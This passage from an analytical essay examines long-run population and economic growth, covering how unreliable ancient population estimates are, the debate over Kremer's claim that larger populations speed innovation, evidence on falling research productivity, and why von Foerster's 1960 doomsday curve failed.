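Governments could also try to raise birth rates. Jones calls the outcome with a shrinking population and stagnant incomes the "Empty Planet", after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. In his other outcome, the "Expanding Cosmos", population and income both grow exponentially forever. Whether families have slightly more or slightly fewer than two children on average determines which outcome occurs in the long run, though the difference may hardly matter to any one family.

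In Jones's model, parents divide their time between work and raising children. They care about their descendants but ignore the chance that their children will have ideas that benefit everyone, so they have fewer children than would be best for their own family line. Jones compares their choices with those of an imaginary planner who takes these ideas into account.

With β at 2 and λ at 0.75, Jones assumes that parents spend one-eighth of their time on children and that population falls by 0.5% a year. The planner would instead have people spend 46% of their time on children. Population would then grow by 1.16% a year and income by 0.43%. Population could not grow at that rate forever, since today's 8.3 billion people would become more than 800 trillion in a thousand years.

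Delay matters because an extra child's ideas add less and less as the stock of knowledge grows relative to the population. Eventually those ideas no longer justify the time it takes to raise more children, and even the planner lets population shrink. In Jones's example, the planner can no longer avoid this outcome once technology growth falls below 0.1% a year. If growth starts at 1%, his equations imply that takes about 240 years, by which time population would be 30% of its initial size.

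Jones told Gilson that a policy to raise birth rates "doesn't work" if it comes too late. In the model, technology would still start growing faster if population did, but the extra children would no longer be worth the time, judged by the welfare of a family line. The result also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value somewhat faster than Jones assumes, the planner's best path ends in the Empty Planet no matter how early society acts, unless ideas matter much more than he assumes.

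## How far the figures for the distant past can be trusted

Kremer, Roodman and Hanson fitted very different models to much the same figures. The figures for dates before about 1500 are mostly educated guesses, and later compilers copied many of them from earlier compilers. No plausible error could hide the speed-up of the last 250 years, but raising the population estimate for AD 1 by about a third is enough to remove the acceleration between the early farming era and the Middle Ages.

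### The sources for population

Most long-run studies rely on the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. The book gives populations for countries and regions every century or half-century from 400 BC. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that the figures were rough, writing that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." The Yale economic historian Timothy Guinnane collected their remarks about the evidence in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021). They had almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, and none for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century. They gave a population for Burma in 400 BC, although their evidence was a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871.

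McEvedy and Jones filled the gaps by working backwards from the first census, giving similar countries the same growth rate, or considering how many people a region's economy could feed. They gave Afghanistan half the population of Iran in every year before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda identical populations until 1800. They chose the same growth between AD 1 and 1000 for 35% of countries. The world total therefore rests on far fewer independent pieces of evidence than one would expect from the number of countries.

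The figures before 400 BC are even weaker. Kremer writes that they come from archaeological and anthropological evidence. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel finds that Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. They supply the starting populations for seven of the 37 periods in Kremer's regression. Another three come from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey, who multiplied a guess at population density by the area people lived in. For 300,000 BC, he assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre over 85 million square kilometres, or about 1 million people.

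Newer figures for the foraging era are not clearly better. Roodman found an apparent arithmetic error in the paper behind Hanson's figure of half a million people. The density and area in that paper multiply to 9.65 million. When Roodman contacted the paper's author, Kenneth Weiss, Weiss readily assumed that he had made a mistake. Newberry (2023) notes in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* that McEvedy and Jones based their estimate for the period before 10,000 BC partly on the population density of modern gorillas.

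Roodman finds that the published series rarely differ by more than 30% for the same date. But De Long warns that this agreement does not mean that the estimates are correct, "just that they are the same". The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben wrote that he had neither the means nor the time to go over all the evidence. He collected published figures for each country, drew a curve through them and "extended it into the past". Another demographer, John Durand, graded most of Colin Clark's estimates D on a scale from A to D, meaning that they came from assumed growth rates, not data. Because compilers borrowed so much from one another, Kremer's checks against Clark's and Durand's series are less independent than they look.

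The HYDE database, built for research on land use and the environment, is more recent. Newberry considers it the best series from 5000 BC onwards, but mainly because it has better data for the last century. Its older figures are almost the same as the atlas's. HYDE also maps where people lived within each country, but this adds little evidence, because where the compilers had only a national total for a past year, they assumed that people were spread across the country as they are today (Klein Goldewijk 2005). Klein Goldewijk's total for 1700 is 626 million, while other published estimates range from 410 million to 679 million, so the highest is two-thirds above the lowest.

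### How theory enters the estimates

Estimating a region's population from its type of economy makes some tests circular. If McEvedy and Jones gave a region more people because they thought its farming was advanced, their figures cannot be used as evidence that advanced farming led to more people. Guinnane writes that we learn more about the two compilers than about economic growth from a regression on such data. The economist Angus Maddison, whose work underlies most estimates of historical output, preferred McEvedy and Jones's figures for Africa because they had assumed "a more dynamic growth process".

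The compilers also had expectations about the shape of the population curve. McEvedy and Jones put the population of AD 1 at 170 million, well below most other estimates. They defended the figure by saying that it fitted better on the "exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth". Biraben complained in 1979 that most authors avoided the uncertainties of ancient history by assuming fairly regular exponential growth.

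Kremer argues that assuming steady growth would hide any acceleration. That is true when someone uses the assumption to fill the gaps between two known dates, but not when they use it to choose the figure for AD 1. Biraben estimates almost the same population in 1000 as in AD 1, and the United Nations estimates a rise of only 3%. McEvedy and Jones chose a low figure for AD 1, which gave them a rising curve over the next thousand years and lowered the growth rate over the previous ten thousand, creating an acceleration between the two periods.

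Kremer and other economists also rely on the argument that random errors only weaken a statistical link, but Guinnane points out that the errors in the atlas are not random. Its estimates share assumptions, and it rounds large populations more coarsely than small ones. The atlas shows Portugal's population growing by 39% in the fifteenth century, but because of the rounding alone, the increase could be anywhere from 19% to 58%.

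Guinnane also re-examined a 2011 study by Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian, which found that the potato raised population growth in the Old World. Their data split the atlas's African regions into modern countries, so every country in a region automatically had the same growth rate. When he removed these countries, the potato's effect was no longer statistically significant.

World totals avoid the problem of splitting regions, and some rounding errors cancel out when added, but the shared assumptions remain. Guinnane argues that nobody has the correct figures, so nobody can measure how wrong the atlas is. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, summarizes his view slightly inaccurately by calling the atlas's data "wrong".

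### The population of AD 1

Biraben estimated that 255 million people were alive in AD 1. Combined with Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC and 1500, this estimate implies that population growth slowed slightly after AD 1 instead of speeding up. Population would have risen 64-fold in the 10,000 years before AD 1, which is six doublings, or one about every 1,670 years. From AD 1 to 1500 it would have risen by only two-thirds, for a doubling time of about 2,040 years.

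This example mixes two series, since Biraben's own figure for 1500 is 460 million. The table below repeats the calculation with other estimates from the U.S. Census Bureau's table, always starting from 4 million people in 10,000 BC. For Durand, it uses the middle of his range.

| Source of estimates | AD 1 (millions) | 1500 (millions) | Doubling time before AD 1 (years) | Doubling time from AD 1 to 1500 (years) |
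|---|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | 170 | 425 | 1,850 | 1,130 |
| Biraben for AD 1, McEvedy and Jones for 1500 | 255 | 425 | 1,670 | 2,040 |
| Biraben | 255 | 460 | 1,670 | 1,760 |
| Durand | 300 | 490 | 1,610 | 2,120 |
| United Nations (1999) | 300 | 500 | 1,610 | 2,040 |

Only McEvedy and Jones's figures produce an acceleration. With their figure for 1500, the acceleration disappears if the population in AD 1 was at least 231 million, 36% above their estimate. The evidence cannot rule out an error that large. According to Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), serious estimates for the Roman Empire under Augustus differ by a factor of three, even though some of its census figures survive. For the Americas in 1492, estimates differ by a factor of twenty.

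Whether growth appears to accelerate also depends on the figure for 10,000 BC. If 10 million people were alive then, Biraben's later figures give a doubling time of 2,140 years before AD 1 and 1,760 years after it, which is again a mild acceleration.

### Output before 1820

Estimates of output add another layer of assumptions. De Long had Maddison's estimates of income per person from 1820 onwards and wanted to extend them back a million years. He noticed that from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, world population grew faster when income was higher. Each extra percentage point of population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person. De Long assumed that this relationship also held earlier, and used it in reverse to infer income from population growth. In his series without an adjustment for new goods, income is about $340 when population is barely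 growing, so his rule is roughly

income per person = $340 + $1,165 × (population growth in % a year)

For AD 1, he averaged the growth rates of neighbouring periods and got about 0.055% a year, which gives an income of $404.

These incomes cannot be used to test whether richer populations grew faster, because De Long assumed that they did. His output series before 1820 also contains no historical evidence beyond the population figures. Roodman adds that the rule comes from a century in which the world was leaving the Malthusian economy, and may not apply to the long period before it. Maddison later published his own estimates for earlier dates, in which income fell slightly between AD 1 and 1000, from $467 to $453, whereas De Long's rule had given a rise from $404 to $494.

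De Long's preferred series, which Hanson used, also multiplies the growth in income since 1800 by four. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of spending today is on goods that did not exist in 1800, and that ordinary statistics miss most of the benefit. The adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth over the two centuries after 1800 and nothing before then, though Roodman points out that goods became better and more varied in earlier centuries too. Some of the acceleration in this series therefore comes from starting the adjustment in 1800.

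Roodman's own series has a similar weakness, because it ties income to population in the years between Maddison's estimates. It therefore shows average income falling from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

The Maddison Project has continued Maddison's work since his death. Its latest release, *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2023), covers 169 countries and some larger regions from AD 1 to 2022. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) uses this release, with the next update due in April 2027. Newberry found that the regional figures in an earlier release did not add up to a reliable world total.

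To compare incomes between countries, statisticians also need a benchmark year. They compare price levels in that year and project incomes backwards from it. *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2025) discusses the biases that come from using 1990, 2011 or several years together. Better benchmarks can improve these comparisons, but they cannot replace missing records from the ancient world.

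### Garfinkel's regression

Garfinkel tested Kremer's theory on population data up to 1700 and got a 95% range of about −0.2 to 0.5 for the scale exponent, B. That range includes zero, the value for exponential growth, and excludes Kremer's value of one. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for output is just above the range.

The link may be so weak because population in Kremer's own table grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 BC and 200 BC, faster than in any period over the next 1,200 years.

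The result also depends on how much weight long periods get. When Garfinkel gave them more weight, B was significantly above zero for most of the record, but mainly because of one period, from 10,000 BC to 5000 BC. Without that period, B was not clearly positive until around the industrial revolution. Kremer's weighted regression, which did find a link this early, also included the very slow growth of the million years before farming.

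Kremer's table has population rising only from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 5 million in 5000 BC, then growing 13 times as fast over the next 4,000 years. But the Census Bureau's range for 5000 BC goes up to 20 million, and De Long mentions an estimate about eight times as high as the others. If the population in 5000 BC was 20 million, growth slowed after that date, from 0.032% to 0.023% a year.

Garfinkel's method has weaknesses too. He assumed that each period's error was independent, whereas Roodman's model lets shocks affect later growth. Garfinkel accepts that a better method might give a different answer. With perfect data, he would call the record up to 1700 consistent with hyperbolic growth unless B was significantly below 0.5. The actual result is close to that threshold, but he gives it little weight because the data are poor.

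### Radiocarbon dates and genes

Archaeological finds can provide population estimates independent of earlier guesses. Living things absorb radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so archaeologists can date charcoal, bones and seeds. If more people leave more remains, the number of dated finds from each century gives a rough population curve for a region.

Garfinkel examined published curves of this kind. Most show a large surge in population within a few thousand years, which researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming in the region. In many, population then stays flat or falls. Growth rates over the millennia that include the surges are similar to the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500, which is hard to reconcile with growth accelerating smoothly through the farming era. But different regions surged at different times, so world population would have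 risen more steadily than the population of any one region.

In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano argues that a noisy accelerating process would also produce surges like these. He notes that researchers date the break differently in each region, often long after farming began there. They may be calling farming "intensive" only because population had started to rise. Garfinkel agrees that this is possible.

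The number of finds also depends on much besides population. Remains disappear over time, so older periods look emptier than they were. If 3.6% of the surviving remains vanished every century, a constant population would seem to grow by 0.037% a year, which equals the average growth rate between 10,000 BC and AD 1. These losses would create a false acceleration if recent remains vanished at a higher rate than old ones, but not if the rate were constant. Archaeologists try to correct for such losses, but people also leave different amounts behind when they change how they live. Christiano therefore distrusts the curves most around the start of farming, when changes in population growth would be most interesting. Garfinkel gives about a one-in-three chance that the curves are almost useless for telling a long acceleration from separate jumps. He thinks the other ancient data probably are useless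 for this purpose.

Geneticists can also check the figures by estimating when mutations in people alive today first appeared and using the number from each period to infer how the population was changing. A study cited by Newberry (Gignoux, Henn and Mountain, 2011) found that population growth after the invention of farming was five times as fast as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. Skeletons also suggest that birth rates rose sharply, though higher death rates could have offset some of the increase.

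This supports the view that growth changed when farming began, but it does not show whether growth kept accelerating afterwards. Genetic data also reflect the size of the breeding population from which modern people descend, which can be much smaller than the number alive at the time. For this reason, Roodman rejects one genetic estimate of the population two million years ago.

### Christiano's reply

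Christiano thinks discarding the noisy figures for AD 1 to 1500 removes only a small part of the evidence. He considers the periods before 10,000 BC, from 10,000 BC to 1500, and after 1500 about equally important. He estimates that changes in growth within the middle period make up about a sixth of the total evidence.

He also argues that population must have grown more slowly before AD 1. If it rose fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. The figures for early population are uncertain, but not by that much.

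A fivefold increase is higher than the usual estimates, but the argument also works with lower ones. In Kremer's table, population rose 3.6-fold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had grown at that rate before AD 1, the world population in 10,000 BC would have been only about 93,000. The same calculation with Biraben's figures of 255 million in AD 1 and 679 million in 1700 gives about 800,000, slightly below the lowest estimate in the Census Bureau's table. Biraben's figures therefore still imply some acceleration, but this result depends on the rapid growth between 1500 and 1700.

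Garfinkel replies that one unusually fast period does not establish a trend, since it could be noise. He agrees that population grew much more between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500, but doubts that the figures are good enough to show the exact shape of the rise. He notes that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by as much as 15%.

### What the figures can support

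The highest and lowest estimates in the Census Bureau's table provide a rough test of how reliable each part of the record is. The table below shows the shortest and longest average doubling times consistent with those estimates.

| Period | Shortest doubling time (years) | Longest doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 1,160 | 2,450 |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 900 | 17,150 |
| 1500 to 1750 | 212 | 1,140 |
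| 1750 to 1900 | 101 | 218 |
| 1900 to 1950 | 69 | 112 |

From 1500 onwards, the ranges of growth estimates for successive periods overlap only at their extremes, so we can be very confident that growth accelerated up to 1950. For AD 1 to 1500, the range is so wide that growth could have been faster than before, about the same, or close to zero. The published estimates are not independent, so the true uncertainty may be larger than these ranges.

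Averages over very long periods are more reliable than the individual figures. If the population of 10,000 BC was twice as large as Kremer assumed, the average growth rate over the next 10,000 years falls by only 0.007 percentage points. But a 25% error in the population of the year 1000 changes growth over the next century by more than 0.2 points, which is more than the entire rate Kremer's table gives for that century. The data can therefore support the claim that population grew faster under farming than under foraging, but not detailed claims about which ancient centuries had fast or slow growth. They also cannot show whether forager populations grew slowly or not at all. Christiano agrees that zero growth before farming would count against a continuous acceleration.

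The figures are also too weak to give a reliable scale exponent for the years before the industrial revolution. Roodman's standard error of 0.05 comes from fitting one series that includes the modern acceleration, and it does not cover most of the doubts about how compilers built the ancient figures. His test of moving all the figures up or down together does not cover an error in the figure for one important date, such as AD 1, which would raise estimated growth on one side of that date and lower it on the other.

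World totals therefore cannot show whether growth accelerated throughout the farming era, as Kremer's theory predicts, or changed mainly around the industrial revolution. His supporters need other evidence to show that larger populations innovated faster before 1500.

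## Whether more people bring faster technical progress

The acceleration view and the stagnation view both assume that technology improves faster when there are more people to improve it. If population has little effect on technical progress, population growth did not cause the long acceleration, and population decline need not end economic growth. World totals from before 1500 are too unreliable to test this assumption, so the evidence has to come from comparisons between regions and from data on modern research.

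### How population could matter

In the simplest mechanism, each person has some chance of having a useful idea, which everyone can use because ideas are nonrival. Kremer takes this argument from the economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon, and also considers other ways population could affect invention. Kuznets noted that innovation clusters in cities, where people meet more often and can specialise. If so, a hundred million people scattered across a continent would invent less than the same number living close together. Market size could matter too, since an inventor with more customers has more to gain. But people in a large population may duplicate one another's work. In Jones's notation, these effects raise or lower λ, which measures how strongly research output responds to the number of people.

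The economist Ester Boserup argued that people adopt better technology when crowding forces them to. Kremer objects that if that were so, rising incomes should have weakened the incentive to invent, but incomes and invention rose together.

Institutions and openness could matter more than any of these. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one reader attributes Europe's lead to its political fragmentation. Rival states tried different laws and policies, and competition pushed them to adopt the ones that worked. If this is right, a large empire could invent less than a group of small states with the same total population.

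### Regions cut off by rising seas

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions. The Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island then had almost no contact for thousands of years. Kremer treats this as a natural experiment. If every region started with the same technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have invented faster.

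| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | Foraging, with boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | Foraging, without those tools |
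| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | Inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after separation |

The area for Flinders Island comes from Kremer's text. His table gives a figure ten times as large, apparently by mistake, but the island is the smallest region either way.

The ranking by technology matches the ranking by land area. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect, the chance of this match would be 1 in 24 for the four regions that still had inhabitants, and 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

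Those odds assume that the regions were alike in every other relevant way, but their climates differed. More than half of Australia gets less than 30 centimetres of rain a year, while most of Tasmania has a fairly favourable climate. Tasmania may even have been more densely populated than Australia, though Kremer thinks it had fewer people per unit of good land. The Old World was also less unified than the comparison implies, because very little technology crossed the Sahara. With only five cases, one or two such differences could produce the whole pattern.

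Tasmania is the most striking case, but it is disputed. Kremer follows an account by Jared Diamond in which the Tasmanians lacked bone tools, stone tools with handles and the ability to make fire. Archaeological evidence shows that they had once made bone tools, but they probably also invented a crude boat about 4,000 years ago. Scholars have challenged parts of Diamond's account, especially the claim about fire. Even if the account is right, the simple model does not explain the lost skills, because small populations in the model invent slowly but never forget. Kremer suggests that very small groups may lose knowledge faster than they create it. But Tasmania had at most about 5,000 people, so its losses are weak evidence on whether a world of 400 million invents faster than a world of 200 million.

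Kremer also used the model to predict each region's density in 1500. He started every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre and set the strength of the population effect so that the Old World would reach 4.85. The model then gives 0.031 for Tasmania and 0.034 for Australia, which are about right, but only 0.056 for the Americas, less than a sixth of the figure in the table. The table's population of 14 million for the Americas is near the low end of estimates, so the true error may be larger. Kremer can raise the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2 by starting with 10 million people worldwide and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region.

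A bigger problem is that matching the Old World's density requires population growth to rise by 3.35 percentage points for each additional billion people, more than six times the slope in Kremer's main regression. At that rate, the Old World's population of 407 million would have been growing by 1.36% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite 73 years later. In Kremer's table, world population grew by only 0.25% a year between 1500 and 1600. The comparison therefore gives some support to the idea that larger populations invent more, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how much more.

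Kremer adds two less isolated examples, Britain and Japan. Britain lost its land bridge around 5500 BC and fell behind the rest of Europe until immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. This fits the theory, but it equally supports the view that contact with other people matters more than the size of a region's own population.

### From technology to population

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested the other half of Kremer's theory, that better technology led to more people but not to richer ones. In their model, parents spend a fixed share γ of their income y on children, and each child costs ρ. Each adult therefore has γy/ρ surviving children. Population is stable when that number is one, so in the long run

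y = ρ/γ

Technology does not appear in this equation. It affects only population density, which in the long run is proportional to it.

To test this, Ashraf and Galor compared countries in AD 1, 1000 and 1500. Dense populations might invent more, so a correlation between technology and density would not show which caused the other. They measured technology by how long ago farming began in each country, since early farmers had more time to develop writing, cities and science. They then used only the variation predicted by the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication in each region, which later inventions could not have affected. They also controlled for latitude, climate, access to waterways and distance from the technological leaders of the time.

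Countries with better technology or more productive land had significantly denser populations at all three dates. The estimated effects on income per person were indistinguishable from zero and, in percentage terms, about a tenth as large as those on density. Ashraf and Galor also found that countries whose technology improved more between 1000 BC and AD 1 had larger increases in density over the next thousand years, while their incomes hardly changed.

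These results support the Malthusian half of Kremer's model. But the population figures come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, and the compilers' assumptions may account for some of the link between technology and density.

Ashraf and Galor do not test whether a larger population speeds up invention. They point out that their predictions follow equally from models in which technology improves on its own and models in which population drives it. Their method also suggests another explanation for Kremer's ranking of the isolated regions. If the supply of wild species determined when farming began, and an early start led to better technology, the Old World could have been ahead because it had more useful plants and animals, regardless of its population.

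### Why large countries do not grow faster

Kremer's example of Belgium shows why large countries need not grow faster than small ones: countries can use one another's inventions.

Delays do not change this. Suppose technology in the leading countries improves by 2% a year and reaches another country 20 years late. That country's technology is always about a third less advanced, but it also improves by 2% a year, whether the country has one million people or one billion. If ideas spread, we should expect no link between a country's population and its growth rate, whether world population determines how fast ideas arrive or has no effect at all. Comparing countries' growth rates therefore cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

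Kremer's separate regressions for Europe, China and India are slightly more informative. Growth rose by 1.55 percentage points for each additional billion people in Europe, 1.21 in China and 4.08 in India, compared with 0.524 for the world. Shared ideas between regions could explain the steeper slopes, because each region's population rose along with a world population several times as large. But since all these populations rose together, the regressions cannot identify which regions' ideas contributed to growth.

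Ideas may spill over from one country to another, so comparing countries is not a fair test of the theory. Very few fair tests remain, because there is only one world to observe. Kremer accepts that over shorter periods, differences in institutions may affect a country's research output more than differences in population do.

### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses modern data to measure research productivity more directly, dividing the growth rate of technology by the effective number of researchers. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth rate of technology has fallen by a little under half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of about 41, or roughly 5% a year, which halves it about every 14 years.

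The best-known example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

These figures can be turned into estimates of β, the parameter that measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is one and technology grows steadily, then

β = growth rate of research effort / growth rate of technology

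For the whole economy, β is about 3.1, so each doubling of technology makes further progress about eight times as hard. For computer chips, β is about 0.2. Chip density doubled about 20 times in four decades while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling required only about 15% more researchers than the last. Research productivity fell quickly per year in both cases, but chips improved far more for the same fall in productivity.

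The number for the whole economy depends on the assumption that ideas and output grow at the same rate. If regulation or weak competition slowed growth, ideas would appear to be getting harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies the step from research to patents separately from the step from patents to growth. It links patent records to census data on all US private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

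In their data, as in those of Bloom and colleagues, research spending rose threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar increased. A 10% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more by 2016. Earlier evidence of decline came partly from publicly listed companies, whose patents per research dollar did fall, although their highly cited or breakthrough patents per dollar rose.

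The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken either. The part of firms' growth not linked to patents declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas. They also warn that patents cover only some ideas, and that their estimates do not prove that more research spending caused the additional patents.

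Their finding is easier to reconcile with Jones's model than the title suggests. Suppose each researcher produces one patent a year and each patent adds a fixed amount to technology. Patents per researcher stay constant, but each patent raises the level of technology by a smaller percentage than the last. Steady growth then requires ever more researchers, which corresponds to a β of one. Rising patents per researcher would imply a β below one, but it could still be positive. This reasoning assumes that a patent represents the same amount of progress in every decade, which is doubtful.

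Two other challenges accept the overall slowdown but explain it differently. Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) quotes a study of US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, which found that the returns to firms' research had risen sharply. The study infers that competitors' innovations now make each firm's research obsolete sooner. A firm can then gain much more from its research than the economy does, because some of the firm's gain comes from overtaking rivals. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* (2025) suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

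If either explanation is right, better policy might restore some of the lost growth without more researchers. But there is direct evidence that research has become harder. The economist Benjamin Jones found that as knowledge grows, inventors are older when they make their first invention and work in larger teams.

### When harder ideas still allow acceleration

Falling research productivity slows growth only if the number of researchers does not rise fast enough to make up for it. In Jones's model, technology grows at the rate g = r·P^λ·A^(−β), where P is the number of people doing research. The growth rate itself changes at a proportional rate of

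λ·n − β·g

where n is the growth rate of P. Growth accelerates when the first term is larger than the second. With λ at one and β at 3, research effort that grows by 4.3% a year can sustain technology growth of about 1.4%. If research effort grew by 6%, technology growth would accelerate towards 2%, even though ideas were getting harder to find just as quickly.

In the Malthusian economy, better technology increased the population. If landowners received a third of output, the population growth rate n was three times the rate of technological growth g, and growth accelerated whenever β was below 3λ. If λ was one, growth would accelerate even if each doubling of technology made ideas nearly eight times as hard to find. A smaller share for land would allow a higher β.

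This is why the estimate of β matters so much for Kremer's theory. Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that with a more recent estimate, the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth. The next table shows the scale exponent, B, that different values of β would imply for a Malthusian economy.

| Basis for the values | λ | β | B if land's share is 1/3 | B if land's share is 1/5 |
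|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer's calibration | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Computer chips | 1 | 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Each idea adds a fixed amount | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Whole US economy | 1 | 3.1 | −0.03 | 0.38 |

Kremer calibrated his model so that technology grows 2% a year when population grows 1%, which requires λ to be twice β. He also required B to equal one, to match the historical record, so his values are not independent evidence of acceleration.

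Kremer compared technology growth with population growth, while Bloom and colleagues compared it with growth in research effort, which grew several times as fast as population. Kremer's comparison understates how much harder ideas have become to find if much of modern growth came from a rising share of people in research. Bloom and colleagues' comparison may overstate it, because engineers, mechanics and farmers made many improvements in the 1930s that did not count as formal research. Neither method uses data from the farming era. If λ were one and land's share a third, Roodman's B of 0.56 for population would require a β of about 1.3, which lies between the two estimates. The modern evidence therefore does not rule out hyperbolic growth in the past, but it does not independently support it.

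### How much premodern growth came from invention

Even with the right value of β, the model would explain only the part of growth that came from new ideas. Garfinkel thinks this part was fairly small before industrialisation. Drawing on an economic history of China, he attributes much of its growth between about AD 200 and 1800 to new crops, more farmland and better use of resources. Farmers adopted fast-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, and later American crops. They terraced hills and turned marshes into rice paddies. Larger markets and changes in property rights helped people use land and labour more efficiently. New machines and farming methods seem to have mattered much less.

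A new variety of rice still partly fits Kremer's theory, because it is close to a nonrival idea. Any number of farmers can eventually grow it. But China got Champa rice through contact with its neighbours, not because it had more inventors of its own. Terraces fit the theory less well, since each one feeds only the people who farm it. A larger population can build more terraces, but this does not make growth accelerate the way shared inventions do.

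China's history also shows how weak the link between population and invention can be. Vaclav Smil considers the early Han dynasty, from about 200 BC to AD 1, the most inventive time and place before nineteenth-century Britain. By Kremer's figures, China then had 42 to 53 million people. In 1750, during a period of little technical progress, it had 225 million. One country's history cannot refute a theory about the whole world, but in China other factors evidently outweighed a fourfold or fivefold difference in population.

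Roodman replies that economists use "technology" to mean everything that affects how much people produce from given resources, including laws and customs. A larger population also contains more societies that can try different arrangements and copy what works. Garfinkel doubts that institutions and culture accumulate the way inventions do.

He also applies the model to an extreme case, which he admits is unfair. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, then a population of foragers in 10,000 BC as large as today's world population should soon have innovated faster than we do, because all the easy discoveries were still to be made. The model avoids this conclusion if research productivity per person, r, has risen since then, for example through writing and organised science. Kremer himself finds it plausible that r rose around the industrial revolution. When he uses data only up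 to 1960, some of his tests show a break in the relationship between population and growth around 1800.

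## What the slowdown since the 1960s shows

Most of the long-run record is historians' guesswork, but the data since 1960 are good, and growth stopped speeding up in that period. The population growth rate has fallen by more than half since its peak in the late 1960s. Output growth dropped in the 1970s and has mostly stayed between 3% and 4% a year since.

### Von Foerster's curve and the outcome

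The table sets the curve that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published in 1960 beside later United Nations estimates.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Difference (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | +0.2 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | +0.5 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.1 | +0.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | −0.7 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | −18.7 |

For more than thirty years, population stayed above the curve. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" there. The curve caught up around the end of 1994. In 1997, Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* gave a population of 5.8 billion, while the curve had reached 6.2 billion.

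Accounts differ on when the forecast began to fail. The historian Alan MacEachern, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), puts it around 1993. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025) write in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* that the divergence was evident from the late 1970s. Population was still above the curve then, but its growth rate was falling behind the curve's. Population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, while the curve rose by 1.6%. Both grew by about 1.9% a year in the 1970s. In the 1980s, population grew by 1.8% a year and the curve by 2.4%.

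The hyperbolic growth hypothesis is about growth rates, so it had already failed when Umpleby's article appeared. Population had grown unusually fast in the 1960s, which had put it ahead of the hyperbolic curve, and that lead took years to disappear.

World population was around 8.3 billion a month before the forecast date, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The forecast curve had reached that level in 2004. Even if the singularity came five and a half years late, in 2032, as the published margin of error allows, the same curve would give about 33 billion people today. Population growth has slowed from its peak of about 2.1% a year in 1968 to 0.83%.

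The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This criticism is only partly fair, because the 1960 paper called for families of slightly more than two children, close to the world's current total fertility rate of 2.3. But the paper missed that most parents would have families of about that size without a "peoplo-stat" to control them.

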